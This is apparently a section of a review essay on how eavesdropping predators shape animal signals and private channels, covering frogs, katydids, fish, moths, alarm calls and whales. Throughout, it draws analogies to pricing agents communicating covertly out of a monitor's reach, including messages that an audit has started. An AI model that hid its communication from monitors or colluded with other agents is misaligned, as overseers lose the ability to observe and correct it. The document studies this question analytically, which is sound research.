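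Leavell and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the males in the pool. Strong swat ripples alone made them add about 0.44 chucks per call and call slightly faster. The researchers then offered females a choice between the calls of a swatting male, at 0.34 calls per second with one chuck each, and those of a rival responding to the swats, at 0.5 calls per second with an average of 1.75 chucks. The females chose the rival with an estimated probability of 83%. The five bats showed no clear preference, at an estimated 54%.

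The rival gained because his neighbour's calling had declined, not because his own extra effort made him more attractive than he had been before the swats. In a separate test, females showed no clear preference between his new calls and those of an ordinary male that was not swatting.

The researchers based the rival's calls in these tests on males that had heard no calls and felt only swat ripples, whereas a real neighbour calls between swats while under attack. When the researchers alternated calls with swat ripples, the listening males still added chucks, but they called more slowly than in silence. The 83% figure may therefore overstate the rival's advantage. On the other hand, the females in that test heard only the calls, and Leavell and colleagues found in 2025 that females are less likely to choose a male the more often he swats, so the swatting male may lose mates for that reason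 too.

Eavesdropping can thus make one sender less conspicuous and his neighbour more conspicuous. A biologist who recorded only the males under attack would probably overestimate how much the midges had quietened the chorus. Researchers could make the same mistake with learning agents if they measured only the agent receiving the penalty.

### Bats learn which calls to pursue

Some frogs and toads are toxic or too large for a fringe-lipped bat to handle, so the bat also needs to know which calls to ignore. Popular Science's *Young bats develop a 'caller ID' to avoid poisonous prey* describes how Logan James and colleagues tested whether bats have to learn this. The researchers played the calls of 15 local frog and toad species to wild-caught adult and juvenile bats. Adults responded more strongly to palatable species than to unpalatable ones. Juveniles on average did not, although a closer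 analysis showed that they could already tell the larger species by their calls but had not yet learned which species were toxic.

The researchers infer that the bats learn the difference through experience. They compared bats of different ages, so the result could partly reflect maturation, but earlier experiments had shown that these bats learn readily. Evolution has shaped the bats as well. Purdue University's *Love bites* (2014) reports that these bats hear lower frequencies than other bats.

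In the payoff model, d changes as the eavesdropper learns. A bat can change its response within its lifetime, while a frog population needs generations to evolve a different call. The juveniles' mistakes also suggest that an unfamiliar call might not be safe to use, since young bats seem to approach many kinds of call before learning which ones to avoid. But James and colleagues tested only the calls of existing species, so nobody knows how the bats would respond to a new one.

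### Frogs in towns, where bats are rare

If eavesdroppers limit how conspicuous a signal is, it should become more conspicuous where they are scarce. Halfwerk, Blaas and Kramer (2019), in *Adaptive changes in sexual signalling in response to urbanization*, came close to testing this by comparing túngara frogs at eleven pairs of urban and forest sites. They recorded the males, then broadcast male calls at both kinds of site and counted the females, bats and midges that came. They also gave females a choice between urban and forest calls.

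Bats and midges were rare in the towns, and urban males' calls attracted more females. UT Austin's *Females Prefer City Frogs’ Tunes* describes the urban calls as more complex. These findings are good evidence that eavesdroppers make forest frogs call less conspicuously, but they don't isolate the eavesdroppers' effect. Towns also have more noise and artificial light, and Halfwerk and colleagues attribute the change to sexual selection as well as to the weaker threat from predators and parasites.

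Even in the forest, the frogs have only a less conspicuous version of the same call. Females prefer the conspicuous version, and the alternatives tested so far either make a male less attractive or still let bats eavesdrop. Strong eavesdropping therefore need not produce a covert signal, even over evolutionary time. This may not hold for pricing agents, because an agent has no obvious reason to prefer a partner whose messages are easy for others to notice.

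The researchers also moved males from five urban and five forest populations to new sites to see how far each frog could adjust its calls. Urban males made less complex calls in the forest, so part of the difference between the populations is a flexible response to local conditions. Forest males kept their simpler calls in town, even though few bats were there to hear them.

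## When do animals switch to a channel their predators cannot sense?

Unlike túngara frogs, some animals can signal to mates without their main predator detecting it, usually because the mates have a sense that the predator lacks. The most thoroughly measured example is a katydid from Barro Colorado, the Panamanian island where Ryan and colleagues watched bats eat frogs. Males make an airborne call that bats overhear. They also shake the plant they sit on, which sends vibrations that bats cannot detect. They shake it far more on some nights than on others, though apparently not because of the bats.

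### A katydid with two channels

*The Signaller's Dilemma* (Römer, Lang and Hartbauer, 2010) compared the two channels, ultrasound and vibration. Each call is a 24-millisecond burst of ultrasound, and a male makes only 5 to 11 a minute, so he is audible less than 0.5% of the time. To send a vibration, he jerks his body up and down for about a second.

| | Airborne call | Plant vibration |
|---|---|---|
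| Range | 22–35 m | about 4 m |
| Carbon dioxide produced per signal | 0.73 µl | 4.89 µl |
| Signals that the receiver's nerves detected | 84–89% | 95% |
| False alarms per minute | 15–16.5 | 1.1 |

The researchers measured the call's range by recording from a hearing neuron in a live katydid as they carried the insect away from a speaker, until the neuron barely responded. To test the vibrations, they shook a bromeliad, the katydid's favourite roosting plant, which has leaves up to 3 metres long, and measured the movement at several points. They then replayed those movements to the vibration sensors in another katydid's legs. The signal was strong enough at every point for a female on any leaf to sense the male, though a female on a different plant probably could not.

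The male uses almost seven times as much energy on a vibration as on a call, measured by the carbon dioxide he gives off. Römer and colleagues doubt that this limits him much, because walking and flying use more energy than either signal.

The vibrations are a more reliable signal than the calls. A detection here is a burst of nerve activity well above the usual level, and a false alarm is a detection when there was no signal. If a male signals six times a minute, then each minute a female's nerves would register about five of his calls and about 16 false alarms from forest noise, so fewer than one detection in four would be real. With vibrations, about five in six detections would be real. Her brain may well filter out some of the false alarms, so these figures probably overstate how often she would mistake noise for a signal.

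The researchers also recorded 26 males on nights with different amounts of moonlight, each alone in a small box for one night. Around new moon, the males averaged almost 600 calls and fewer than 100 vibrations. Around full moon, they made about as many calls but more than 700 vibrations, and the ratio of calls to vibrations fell from 9.2 to 1.1. The males added vibrations without giving up any calls, although Römer and colleagues describe this as a switch to private signalling. A recording of the sound alone would have missed the change.

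The bats that hunt these katydids by ear are less active at full moon. The forest is also about 13 decibels (dB) quieter then, apparently because many other insects and frogs call less, so females should hear a call more easily. If bats were the only danger, full moon would be a good time for males to call.

Römer and colleagues therefore attribute the shift to predators that hunt by sight. A female who walks or flies towards a distant male in bright moonlight is easy to see. If fewer females make the journey, a long-range call benefits the male less, and he may do better by signalling to females already on his plant. This is plausible, but the researchers did not observe the females' journeys or the predators that might catch them. Males also called no less at full moon, although the explanation suggests they should.

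Noise may be another reason to send vibrations through the plant. One male, recorded at half moon, vibrated for more than half an hour at the start of the evening, when the forest is noisiest, and started calling only later.

The bats still catch many of these katydids. Over 86 days, the researchers collected 924 katydid wings under the roost of a family of three bats, and 202 of the wings (22%) came from this species. This doesn't show that its quiet habits are useless, because it is one of the most common katydids on the island and the study did not compare its share of the wings with its share of the katydids in the forest. But a male still has to call to reach females on other plants, and his vibrations don't hide him from bats while he calls.

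### Ultraviolet ornaments

Male northern swordtails, small fish from Mexico, have stripes that reflect ultraviolet light. *A private ultraviolet channel in visual communication* (Cummings, Rosenthal and Ryan, 2003) tested whether the stripes attract females without attracting the Mexican tetra, the swordtails' main predator.

In the experiment described in Science News' *Secret Signal*, researchers placed a female in a tank with a male at each end and used a filter to block the UV light from one male's markings. The male whose UV stripes were visible was twice as likely to attract her. Tetras, whose eye lenses block UV light, paid him no extra attention when tested in the same tank with the same males.

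The experiment shows that the channel is private today, but not why it evolved. A comparison between species gives some evidence that predation by tetras selected for UV signals. Swordtail species that live among more tetras reflect more UV. Males of a close relative that lives far from tetras reflect very little, and UV plays no part in their communication. However, rivers with many tetras may differ from other rivers in other ways.

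The researchers themselves had missed the UV channel for about 14 years. Ryan's group had been testing whether females prefer males with longer "swords", the tail extensions that give the fish their name, but the results were unclear. Cummings thinks they were unclear because the old tanks inadvertently blocked UV light.

Water and air scatter UV more strongly than longer wavelengths (*Color signaling in conspicuous red sticklebacks*), so UV signals work best at short range. Philip Stoddard, a biologist who studies electric fish, speculated to Science News that staying sensitive to UV may impair long-distance vision, which would explain why not every species uses it.

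Biologists once proposed that songbirds use UV plumage to signal in secret, because most of the mammals that hunt them probably cannot see UV. Stevens and Cuthill (2007), in *Hidden Messages*, object that the main predators of songbirds are often birds of prey, which can see UV.

### Electric signals above a catfish's range

Weakly electric freshwater fish of Africa and the Americas generate small electric fields to navigate and communicate in the dark. Some catfish hunt them and can sense electric fields too. But as far as anyone has measured, catfish respond only to low frequencies, up to about 100 cycles per second. The electric fish also have receptors for higher frequencies.

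The simplest electric signal is a single pulse in which the voltage rises and falls back to zero. Its average voltage is above zero, and any signal with a nonzero average contains energy at the lowest frequencies, where catfish are most sensitive. Most species therefore add a second phase in which the voltage drops below zero. If the two phases balance, the average is zero and the low-frequency energy almost disappears, but other electric fish can still sense the high frequencies.

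Experimenters have tested this on captive predators, beginning with *Predation enhances complexity in the evolution of electric fish signals* (Stoddard, 1999). *Predation and Crypsis in the Evolution of Electric Signaling* (Stoddard, Tran and Krahe, 2019) reviews the results. African catfish and electric eels, which both eat weakly electric fish, attacked electrodes that played their prey's signals. Signals with low-frequency energy attracted them strongly, but balanced signals did not.

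Balancing the signal wastes energy, because the two phases overlap in time and cancel much of what the fish puts into them. Breeding males of several groups lengthen one phase, mostly at night, when they court and spawn. This restores low-frequency energy but gives up some of the protection. Biologists assume that females find the low-frequency energy attractive, but no one had tested that directly when the review appeared. In Panamanian streams with more catfish, fish of one species lengthen the phase less. It isn't known whether they inherit this difference or adjust to the danger around them.

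Several species that produce only a single pulse live where predators are scarce, and another lives in floating meadows with so little oxygen that catfish cannot easily enter. These cases fit the idea that predation selects for balanced signals. However, a common Amazonian species keeps its single pulse even though other fish often bite off parts of its tail. The single pulse may help because it keeps the same shape when the tail is damaged.

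The review states that electric fields "do not constitute a private channel". Its case for partial concealment relies on measurements from North American catfish, which do not hunt electric fish. Limited anatomical evidence suggests that catfish that do hunt them may have evolved to sense higher frequencies.

### A faint song and a blended scent

The male Asian corn borer moth relies on singing quietly. He sings to a female from less than 2 cm away by rubbing scales on his wings against scales on his body. At a distance of 1 cm, the song measures 46 dB, while the louder ultrasonic songs of other moths measure 60 to 125 dB. Recordings from females' hearing nerves indicate that a female must be within about 3 cm to hear the song.

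The song keeps the female from moving away. Fewer pairs mated when researchers deafened females or removed the males' sound-producing scales. Playing a recorded song to females paired with muted males made up for much of the loss. In a later survey of 13 moth species, males of nine produced quiet ultrasound close to females, so the species is not unusual in this respect.

Bernal, Leavell and Page (2023), in *Assessing patterns of eavesdropper risk on sexual signals*, write that faint and high-pitched sounds presumably help animals avoid eavesdroppers. Bats hear ultrasound well, so the moth is protected because they are too far away to hear its faint song. But the song could also be faint because the female is so close, like the "conspiratorial whispers" of Krebs and Dawkins. The male loses little by singing at short range, because he has already found the female by following her scent.

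Bark beetles have to communicate over longer distances. A male pine engraver, a common North American species, bores into a pine tree and attracts others with a scent called ipsdienol. The molecule comes in two mirror-image forms, written (+) and (−). Around the Great Lakes, one of the beetle's main predators is most attracted to the (+) form and another to the (−) form, while the beetles prefer a mixture of the two. The beetles also respond to lanierone, which does nothing by itself but makes ipsdienol much more attractive to them. Lanierone has little or no effect on the predators, and it matters most to the beetles in the season when the predators are most abundant.

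Raffa and Klepzig (1989), in *Chiral escape of bark beetles from predators*, proposed that this mismatch lets some beetles escape, and that predators may partly explain why the scent varies from place to place. New York beetles produce the two forms in roughly equal amounts, while California beetles produce mainly the (−) form, according to *Semiochemical inhibitors for protecting conifers from bark beetles*. But Dahlsten, Six and colleagues (2004), in *Attraction of Ips pini*, found that one Californian predator also prefers the (−) form, which they consider consistent with predators and prey co-evolving. If so, the predator's preference may have evolved to match the beetles' scent, but a single survey cannot show which changed first. Mate choice could also maintain the variation, since males with extreme blends attracted up to 1.8 times as many mates.

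The Great Lakes predators have little reason to follow every change in the scent, because they also eat a related beetle whose scent attracts them strongly. A parasitic wasp that specializes in the pine engraver has scent preferences much closer to the engraver's own. One of the Great Lakes predators also seems to adjust to whatever prey is available. *An enhanced lure for eastern populations of the North American spruce beetle* (2024) cites evidence that this predator responds less to the scents of the engraver and its relatives where a different bark beetle is having an outbreak. A private channel may therefore last longer when the eavesdropper can easily live on other prey.

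### What a private channel costs

In all these cases, the sender exploits a difference between the senses or preferences of the receiver and those of the eavesdropper. Sometimes the receiver's sense probably evolved before the signal. Biologists think that moths evolved ears to detect hunting bats and only later used them for courtship. A new signal should be easier to start when receivers can already sense it, as in Noble's simulation.

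Most of these channels work only at close range, so an animal that needs to attract a distant mate usually has to use a more conspicuous signal first, as the katydid does. The bark beetle's scent works at longer range, but predators can smell it too, although they prefer a different blend.

The other drawbacks vary more. The katydid and the electric fish use extra energy, but the moth's faint song probably requires very little. A female on the right plant can pick out the katydid's private signal more easily than its public one. Under the payoff condition, such a short-range channel can still be the best choice when the only receiver that matters is already within range.

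### Eavesdroppers in the private channel

Biologists long thought that animals could communicate safely by sending vibrations through plants. Virant-Doberlet, Kuhelj and colleagues (2019), in *Predator-Prey Interactions and Eavesdropping in Vibrational Communication Networks*, attribute much of this belief to human senses. People hear airborne sound easily but need equipment to study most vibrations, so biologists assumed that vibrational signals were rare and few predators could intercept them.

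About 200,000 insect species and 40,000 spider species probably communicate by vibration, and more than 20 species may share a single plant's vibrations in a day. Vibrations spread to neighbouring plants through roots and touching leaves, and can cross a gap of several centimetres between overlapping leaves. Some predatory insects and spiders intercept mating vibrations and use them to decide where to hunt. Males are at greater risk than females because they signal for longer and more strongly.

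Virant-Doberlet and colleagues include the katydid study among the work that treated vibration as an escape from eavesdroppers, which is only partly fair. Römer and colleagues claimed that bats cannot detect the vibrations, but acknowledged that spiders might. They found katydid-eating spiders on about one in 25 roosting plants, and judged that vibrating was still less dangerous for the katydids than calling. Nobody has measured that difference directly. Virant-Doberlet and colleagues themselves found only a few studies of predators or parasites exploiting mating vibrations.

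These eavesdroppers were probably using the vibrations long before biologists noticed. In Hawaii, by contrast, researchers have evidence of an eavesdropper evolving to detect a new signal. The fly *Ormia ochracea* finds singing male crickets by ear, and its larvae eat them alive. It arrived in Hawaii before 1989 and began to attack the Pacific field cricket. In the past decade or so, some males have begun to produce quieter, higher-pitched songs, called "purring" and "rattling".

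Wikle, Broder and colleagues (2025), in *Neural and behavioral evolution in an eavesdropper with a rapidly evolving host*, compared flies from Hawaii with flies from Florida, which they took to represent the ancestral population. They raised both groups under the same conditions, so any differences were likely to be inherited. In one experiment, they played recordings of natural songs to flies on a small treadmill and measured how loud each song had to be for a fly to respond.

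| Song | Typical level 25 cm from the cricket | Hawaiian flies respond at | Florida flies respond at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 85 dB | about 29 dB | about 77 dB |
| Rattling | 65 dB | about 45 dB | about 75 dB |
| Purring | 45 dB | about 47 dB | about 66 dB |

The Hawaiian flies were more sensitive to all three songs. Wikle and colleagues believe this is the first evidence of an eavesdropper's hearing evolving rapidly.

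It is less clear how much of the change is a response to the quiet songs. The largest difference between the two groups, about 48 dB, was for the typical song. The flies would have needed to get better at hearing that song anyway, because none of their mainland hosts live in Hawaii. The best evidence of adaptation to purring comes from recordings of the flies' nerves, which showed that Hawaiian flies could detect a tone close to the pitch of purring at a level about 7 dB lower than Florida flies could. But they had a similar advantage at the pitch of the typical song, and a comparison of only two populations can't rule out chance differences.

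The quiet songs still give the crickets considerable protection. Even from 25 cm away, purring is slightly too faint for the average Hawaiian fly to respond to, and in earlier field tests flies found the new songs much less often than the typical one. But Atmos' *'A Quiet Place' Is the Lived Reality for These Hawaiian Insects* reports that the new songs also attract females less effectively.

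## Are faint and hard-to-locate alarm calls a defence against eavesdroppers?

A bird warns its companions because a hawk is nearby, so the hawk may well hear the call. A frog calls for mates whether or not a bat is nearby, but an alarm caller almost always has a likely eavesdropper. For the pricing agents, the nearest equivalent would be a message that the monitor had just begun an audit.

Animals aim some alarms at the predator itself. *The Evolution of Alarm* (2017) gives the example of the banner-tailed kangaroo rat, which drums its feet to let a snake know it has been noticed. This protects the drummer. A warning to companions is harder to explain, because it may draw the predator's attention to the caller. One common explanation is that the companions are often relatives, who share many of the caller's genes. The benefit B in the payoff model then includes their survival, but the caller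 would still do better if the companions could hear the warning and the predator couldn't.

### A whistle with no clear direction

In 1955 the biologist Peter Marler pointed out that small songbirds of several families give different alarms for different predators. They make loud, very short, repeated calls when they find a perched owl or a weasel on the ground, and a thin, high whistle, often written "seeet", when a hawk flies over. Marler argued that the whistle's structure makes the caller hard to locate.

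Animals locate a sound largely by comparing what reaches their two ears. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly sooner, and the delay is easy to notice when the sound starts abruptly. The whistle starts gradually, so the listener has no sharp onset to compare. It also covers a narrow band of pitch, whereas a harsh call contains many frequencies, and the listener can compare what reaches its two ears at each one.

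High pitch can make another cue unreliable. During a steady tone, a listener can compare when the peaks of the sound wave reach each ear. If the ears are 4 cm apart, a sound from one side takes about 0.12 milliseconds to travel between them. That is about a quarter of a cycle at 2 kilohertz (kHz), so the delay is clear. At 8 kHz it is almost a whole cycle, so the peaks at the two ears nearly coincide, as they would if the sound came from straight ahead. High pitch doesn't remove every clue to direction, though, because the head blocks high-pitched sound more than low-pitched sound, making it fainter at the far ear.

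The caller's companions may have trouble locating the whistle too, but they don't need to find the caller to take cover. American robins, for example, respond to a similar call by watching the sky.

In *The Ability of Barn Owls Tyto alba to Discriminate and Localize Avian Alarm Calls*, Schleidt and Shalter (1977) tested Marler's idea by playing alarm calls to ten barn owls in a sound room and watching for head movements. The whistle was one of the two calls that drew the fewest responses, but every owl that responded to it turned towards the source. Schleidt and Shalter concluded that something other than difficulty in locating the call must explain the weak response. However, barn owls are a very demanding test because they can catch prey by sound alone, and birds give the whistle mainly in response to hawks.

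A later experiment came closer to Marler's prediction. Wood, Sanderson and Evans (2000), in *Perception of terrestrial and aerial alarm calls by honeyeaters and falcons*, played calls to brown falcons and to two species the falcons might hunt, the New Holland honeyeater and the noisy miner. All the birds easily located broad-band calls but had difficulty locating the narrow-band alarms for flying predators, although they detected most of these alarms.

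The falcon hears the alarm but can't easily tell where it comes from. That probably makes calling safer, but it is not covert communication. The synchronized calls of pug-nosed tree frogs are similar in this respect.

### What a hawk can hear

The whistle might also protect the caller if hawks hear it poorly. In the 1980s, experimenters tested this on great tits and their main predator, the European sparrowhawk. They trained the birds with rewards to respond to tones, and measured how loud a tone had to be for a bird to respond correctly half the time. Both species heard best at 2 kHz, where the hawk was slightly more sensitive. But at 8 kHz, about the pitch of the great tit's whistle, the tit could hear sounds about 30 dB fainter than the hawk could, or about a thousandth of the power.

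*The adaptive utility of Richardson's ground squirrel (Spermophilus richardsonii) short-range ultrasonic alarm signals* (Wilson and Hare, 2006) cites the resulting ranges: a tit can hear the whistle from 31 m away and a sparrowhawk from only 7 m. A hawk could therefore overhear the call in about 5% of the area in which another tit could hear it.

The tits also seem to use the call when it is safest. They whistle at a distant sparrowhawk and stop as it nears the distance at which it could hear them. When a tit flees from a nearby hawk, it gives a different call, at a pitch that both species hear well. Saving energy would not obviously explain why the tits stop whistling at that distance, but a bird about to be attacked may stop because it has to focus on escaping.

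This is good evidence that the whistle is hard for a sparrowhawk to hear, but not that it evolved for that reason. Tits may already have heard high sounds better than hawks and used them for something else. The hearing gap has also not been found in every comparison. Wood and colleagues found that falcons and songbirds performed similarly, and concluded there was no reliable difference like the one described in Northern Hemisphere species. They tested only one Australian raptor, so others could still have poorer high-frequency hearing than their prey.

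Some owls, however, can hear higher-pitched sounds than songbirds can. In the hearing tests collected in *Evolution and Ecology of Silent Flight in Owls and Other Flying Vertebrates*, the upper limit of hearing was 9.7 kHz for the average songbird and about 13 to 14 kHz for barn owls. A barn owl may clearly hear a whistle that a sparrowhawk can barely hear.

### The ground squirrel's whisper

Richardson's ground squirrels have an alarm call that people can't hear. Wilson and Hare (2004) noticed that 10 of 181 squirrels shown a model predator moved as if they were calling but made only a faint sound of rushing air. Recordings revealed ultrasound at about 50 kHz, far above the usual alarm's pitch of about 8 kHz.

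To find out whether the ultrasound was a warning, the researchers played it to 19 squirrels at another site. The squirrels spent more time on the lookout than when they heard background noise. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of a pure tone of the same pitch from that of the ultrasonic call, while an audible alarm produced a stronger response.

The 2004 report described the call as inaudible to key predators. Two years later, Wilson and Hare reported that hawks, eagles, falcons and owls can't hear sounds that high, but coyotes, red foxes, dogs and cats can. Against those mammals, the squirrel has to rely on the call's short range. Ultrasound fades quickly in air, and the squirrels produce it more quietly than their audible alarm.

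If the squirrels use ultrasonic calls to avoid being overheard, they should prefer them when the predator is too far away to hear them but close enough to hear an ordinary alarm. In Wilson and Hare's test of this, a researcher threw a tan hat towards one squirrel at a time. Of 103 squirrels that called, 87 gave audible alarms, 10 gave ultrasonic ones and 6 mixed the two. The hat landed an average of 2.9 m from the audible callers and 4.0 m from the ultrasonic ones. Each extra metre raised the odds of an ultrasonic rather than an audible call by about 47%.

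The result fits the prediction, but distance from the hat and the thrower explained only about 15% of the variation in call type, and there were few ultrasonic calls to analyse. A distant threat is also less urgent, and Wilson and Hare had suggested in 2004 that the whisper might convey less urgency. That would produce the same pattern even if no predator ever listened. A nearby predator has probably seen the squirrel already, so the squirrel may lose little by calling loudly and might discourage an attack.

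Presenting a hat can't separate these explanations. A better test would present a hawk and a fox at the same distance. Squirrels should whisper more often at the hawk if they exploit the difference in hearing, whereas the predator's hearing should make no difference if they respond only to urgency. Neither study played the call to a predator to see whether it noticed.

The whisper could be most useful around the burrow, where a mother's young are close together and very vulnerable. In a second experiment, Wilson and Hare played ultrasonic alarms to litters that had come above ground within the previous five days. Across 11 litters, the share of time spent on the lookout rose by 18 percentage points during the alarm and by 7 during a burst of noise. The young can evidently use the warning. But the call therefore suits nearby listeners, which would be a reason to call quietly even if there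 were no eavesdropper.

### Whale mothers with calves

Right whale mothers also call quietly when their young are close by. These calls help mother and calf stay together rather than warn of danger, but they carry a similar risk because killer whales or sharks could follow the sound to the calf.

Parks, Cusano and colleagues (2019), in *Acoustic crypsis in communication by North Atlantic right whale mother–calf pairs*, attached recorders to whales off Georgia and Florida. They estimated that 90% of calls from mothers with calves were quiet, compared with 11% of calls from pregnant and juvenile whales. Listeners could detect the louder calls from roughly ten times as far away, for example at 1 km instead of 100 m.

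One female was recorded in January 2016, when she was pregnant, and again in February, when she had a calf. In January, 45 of her 46 calls were loud, compared with 16 of 126 in February. With a calf, she made fewer loud calls per hour even though she called more often overall.

The comparison group consisted of only five recordings from whales without calves. One of those whales made no calls, and another made a single call in 18.5 hours. The difference in how often the two groups made loud calls was not statistically significant, although the difference in the mix of calls was.

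Parks and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve predators. Right whales make loud calls mostly when they socialize, and mothers with young calves keep to themselves. In 13 years of surveys, only 17 of 1,361 sightings of mother–calf pairs included another whale. The researchers suggest this could also explain why southern right whale mother–calf pairs in Brazil, which gather in large groups, make many more loud calls.

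Nielsen, Bejder and colleagues, in *Acoustic crypsis in southern right whale mother–calf pairs*, recorded nine mothers close to the surf in Western Australia. The whales averaged less than one call per dive, although the researchers had expected frequent, quiet calls. They estimated that background noise would drown out a call within 200 m, even in calm seas. Mother and calf were within 15 m of each other more than 90% of the time, so they rarely needed a call that carried further, and a quiet call would be enough even if there were no killer whales to overhear it.

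Humpback mothers and calves may call quietly to avoid being overheard by males of their own species, which can harass the mother and endanger the calf. Indeck, Noad and Dunlop (2022) give this explanation in *Humpback whale adult females and calves balance acoustic contact with vocal crypsis*. They estimated that 86% of the pairs' calls would fade into the background noise within 2 km, while an earlier estimate for humpback groups in general averaged 4 km. The pairs tend to stay about 2.5 km from other groups, which is beyond the estimated range of most of their calls.

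Indeck and colleagues also studied separations between mother and calf, which are common during rest, when the mother makes long dives and the calf surfaces without her. Mothers then called 4.6 times an hour, compared with 1.6 while travelling, but no louder. This could be a deliberate limit on range, but the mothers may have had no need to call louder, because the separations were only tens of metres and half the pairs' calls would carry about 490 m or more.

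### What would count as a response to eavesdropping

A call may be faint because this saves energy, because the listener is nearby (as in the whispers that Krebs and Dawkins described), or because rivals are less likely to hear it. Faintness alone is therefore weak evidence that the call is a response to predators.

The case would be much stronger if studies also showed that the intended receivers hear the call better than the predator does at the distances where they meet the predator, and that the animals use the call more where predation is higher. The first is true of great tits, which hear the call better than sparrowhawks do at those distances. In the whale and ground squirrel studies, nobody tested a predator.

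Places with more hawks will have more hawk alarms of every kind, so researchers comparing places need to measure how birds call per encounter. They can then test whether birds whistle more often, rather than giving a louder alarm, where hawks catch more of them. For whales, researchers could compare mothers in waters with many and few killer whales, at similar distances from their calves and from other adults. The Brazilian whales don't provide this comparison because they differ from the others in how crowded they are.

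Mobbing calls, by contrast, are easy to locate because they are short, harsh and rapidly repeated, and cover a wide band of pitch. Small birds may give them as they gather to harass a hawk that is perched and poses no immediate danger. The great tit's mobbing call also lies in the range that sparrowhawks hear best. One explanation is that mobbing stresses the predator until it leaves. Consla and Mumme (2012) call this the "move on" hypothesis in *Response of Captive Raptors to Avian Mobbing Calls*.

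In the payoff model, C would then be negative, because the caller gains when the predator hears it. When a sparrowhawk is flying in the distance, a tit gives a whistle that the hawk hears poorly, but the same tit gives a call that the hawk hears well when being heard may drive the hawk away. Saving energy wouldn't easily explain that difference. But a mobbing bird also has to attract helpers, so it would need a conspicuous call even if the hawk couldn't hear it.

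### Other prey are listening too

Many other animals use alarm calls that were not meant for them. Magrath, Haff and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, found experimental evidence of this in about 70 vertebrate species. A call that one predator can't hear may therefore still be heard by many other animals.

Fairy-wrens and scrubwrens in Canberra have high-pitched alarm calls, share predators and respond to each other's calls. The fairy-wren's alarm for flying predators peaks at about 9.1 kHz and the scrubwren's at about 7.1 kHz. *Noise constrains heterospecific eavesdropping more than conspecific reception of alarm calls* reports that background noise interferes more with a bird's response to the other species than to its own. Noise may therefore make a call more private even if the caller doesn't change it.

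These listeners usually pose no threat to the caller. In Turner and colleagues' model, listening is most beneficial when the two species are similarly vulnerable to the same predators and the listener is poor at spotting danger itself. Sharing predators doesn't always lead a species to listen. Scimitarbills respond to the alarms of pied babblers, but babblers don't seem to respond to theirs.

Magrath and colleagues point out that if eavesdroppers did harm the caller, selection could favour calls that exclude them. For instance, a dozen birds of another species rushing for cover might show a hawk where to look, even if the hawk never heard the alarm call.

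## How strong is the evidence that eavesdropping changes signals?

Plenty of evidence shows that signals attract enemies, and good evidence from a few species shows that enemies change signals, but very little shows that the change is towards covert communication. Biologists can show fairly easily that a mating call attracts predators by playing the call and counting what turns up. Showing that predators have changed the call is harder, because mates, rivals and habitat affect it too. Even when predators have caused a change, the animals may simply be calling less or not at all, rather than communicating covertly.

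### How much danger a signal adds

*The exploitation of sexual signals by predators* (White, Latty and Umbers, 2022) combined 187 results from 78 experiments. In some experiments, predators or parasites chose between stimuli, and they strongly and consistently preferred the mating signals. In others, researchers placed model animals or recorded signals in the wild and counted attacks. Predators were roughly five times as likely to attack a signalling animal as one that was not signalling, according to White's University of Sydney summary, *Fatal attraction* (2022).

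Calls and scents greatly increased the danger to animals, but visual displays on average did not increase it. White suggests that predators avoid colours they seldom see, or take bright patterns as a warning that the prey can defend itself. An earlier review, Zuk and Kolluru (1998), also found relatively few well-supported cases of enemies exploiting visual signals.

Bernal and colleagues doubt that visual signals are as safe as these results suggest. Ten studies in the analysis found that a conspicuous visual signal reduced the risk of attack, but nine of them used models of animals. Several used clay models that stayed still, although some predators rely on movement to find prey. In another case, the colour was new to predators on that continent, so they may have avoided it because it was unfamiliar.

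In *An Invited Reply* (2023), White and colleagues agree that behaviour matters but do not directly answer the point about models. They describe their estimates as a baseline for the risk before animals do anything to make their signals more private. They also say that the risk is very high on average but varies so much that some future studies should find none. The result for visual signals remains doubtful until more experiments use live or moving animals.

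The two groups also disagree about experiments in which the silent or plain control attracted no attacks. White and colleagues left these out, which removed 101 of 216 records, and Bernal and colleagues think this probably made signalling look safer than it is. White and colleagues reply that the omitted records implied impossibly large effects, with the signal and control averages 8 to 35 standard deviations apart. They add that a silent loudspeaker in an open field is a poor substitute for a silent animal. That is a good reason to leave such records out of an average, but if silence sometimes gives complete protection, leaving them out also removes the experiments that would show it.

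### Attraction without a known change

Evidence that a signal attracts eavesdroppers can be much stronger than evidence that eavesdropping changes the signal, as an experiment published in September 2026 shows. In *Host Call Frequency Drives Attractiveness to an Eavesdropping Micropredator*, Cutajar, Poore and Rowley (2026) played pure tones beside Australian streams to attract midges that bite frogs. Traps playing a 0.8 kHz tone caught an average of 74 midges in two hours, while silent traps caught 0.36. Traps playing tones of 2.3 kHz and above did not catch significantly more midges than silent traps.

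The smallest local frogs call at pitches above the range that attracts midges. Cutajar and colleagues suggest that midges may have helped keep those calls high, because bites could do more harm to a small frog. However, small animals tend to make high-pitched sounds anyway. The lowest pitch that attracted midges also closely matched that of the lowest-calling local frog, so the midges may have adapted to the frogs.

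Predation risk can even favour a conspicuous signal. Male fiddler crabs of one species build an arching mound of sand at the burrow entrance, and females use the mounds to find mates. *A Preference for a Sexual Signal Keeps Females Safe* (Kim, Christy and Choe, 2007) reports an experiment that increased the risk females perceived from crab-eating birds. The greater the perceived risk, the more the females were attracted to males with mounds. The mound helps a searching female avoid predators, so a male that made himself harder to find would lose mates when the danger was highest.

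Where enemies clearly change signalling, the animal usually goes quiet for a while. Male lesser waxmoths, which court with ultrasound, typically stop when they hear a bat. Edomwande and Barbosa (2020), in *The influence of predation risk on mate signaling and mate choice*, found that the risks males take depend partly on how attractive their competitors are. Like the túngara frog's pauses, the moths' silence is a temporary response by individuals and leaves the signal itself unchanged.

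### The crickets that stopped singing

The best evidence of an inherited change comes from the Pacific field cricket in Hawaii, the only place where it lives alongside the parasitic fly *Ormia ochracea*.

In the 1990s, the biologist Marlene Zuk found that the fly had infested about a third of these crickets on Kauai. In 2001 she heard only one male calling, and in 2003 she heard none. She assumed nothing was there until crickets appeared in the light of her headlamp, Susan Milius reported in Science News. There were more crickets than there had been for years, but few of the males could sing.

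A male cricket sings by dragging a scraper on one wing across a row of teeth on the other. The silent males had a mutation, called flatwing, that left them without working sound-producing structures. Zuk, John Rotenberry and Robin Tinghitella described them in 2006, and Tinghitella's breeding experiments indicated that one or two genes were responsible. *Field cricket genome reveals the footprint of recent, abrupt adaptation* describes the mutation as being inherited like a single gene on the X chromosome.

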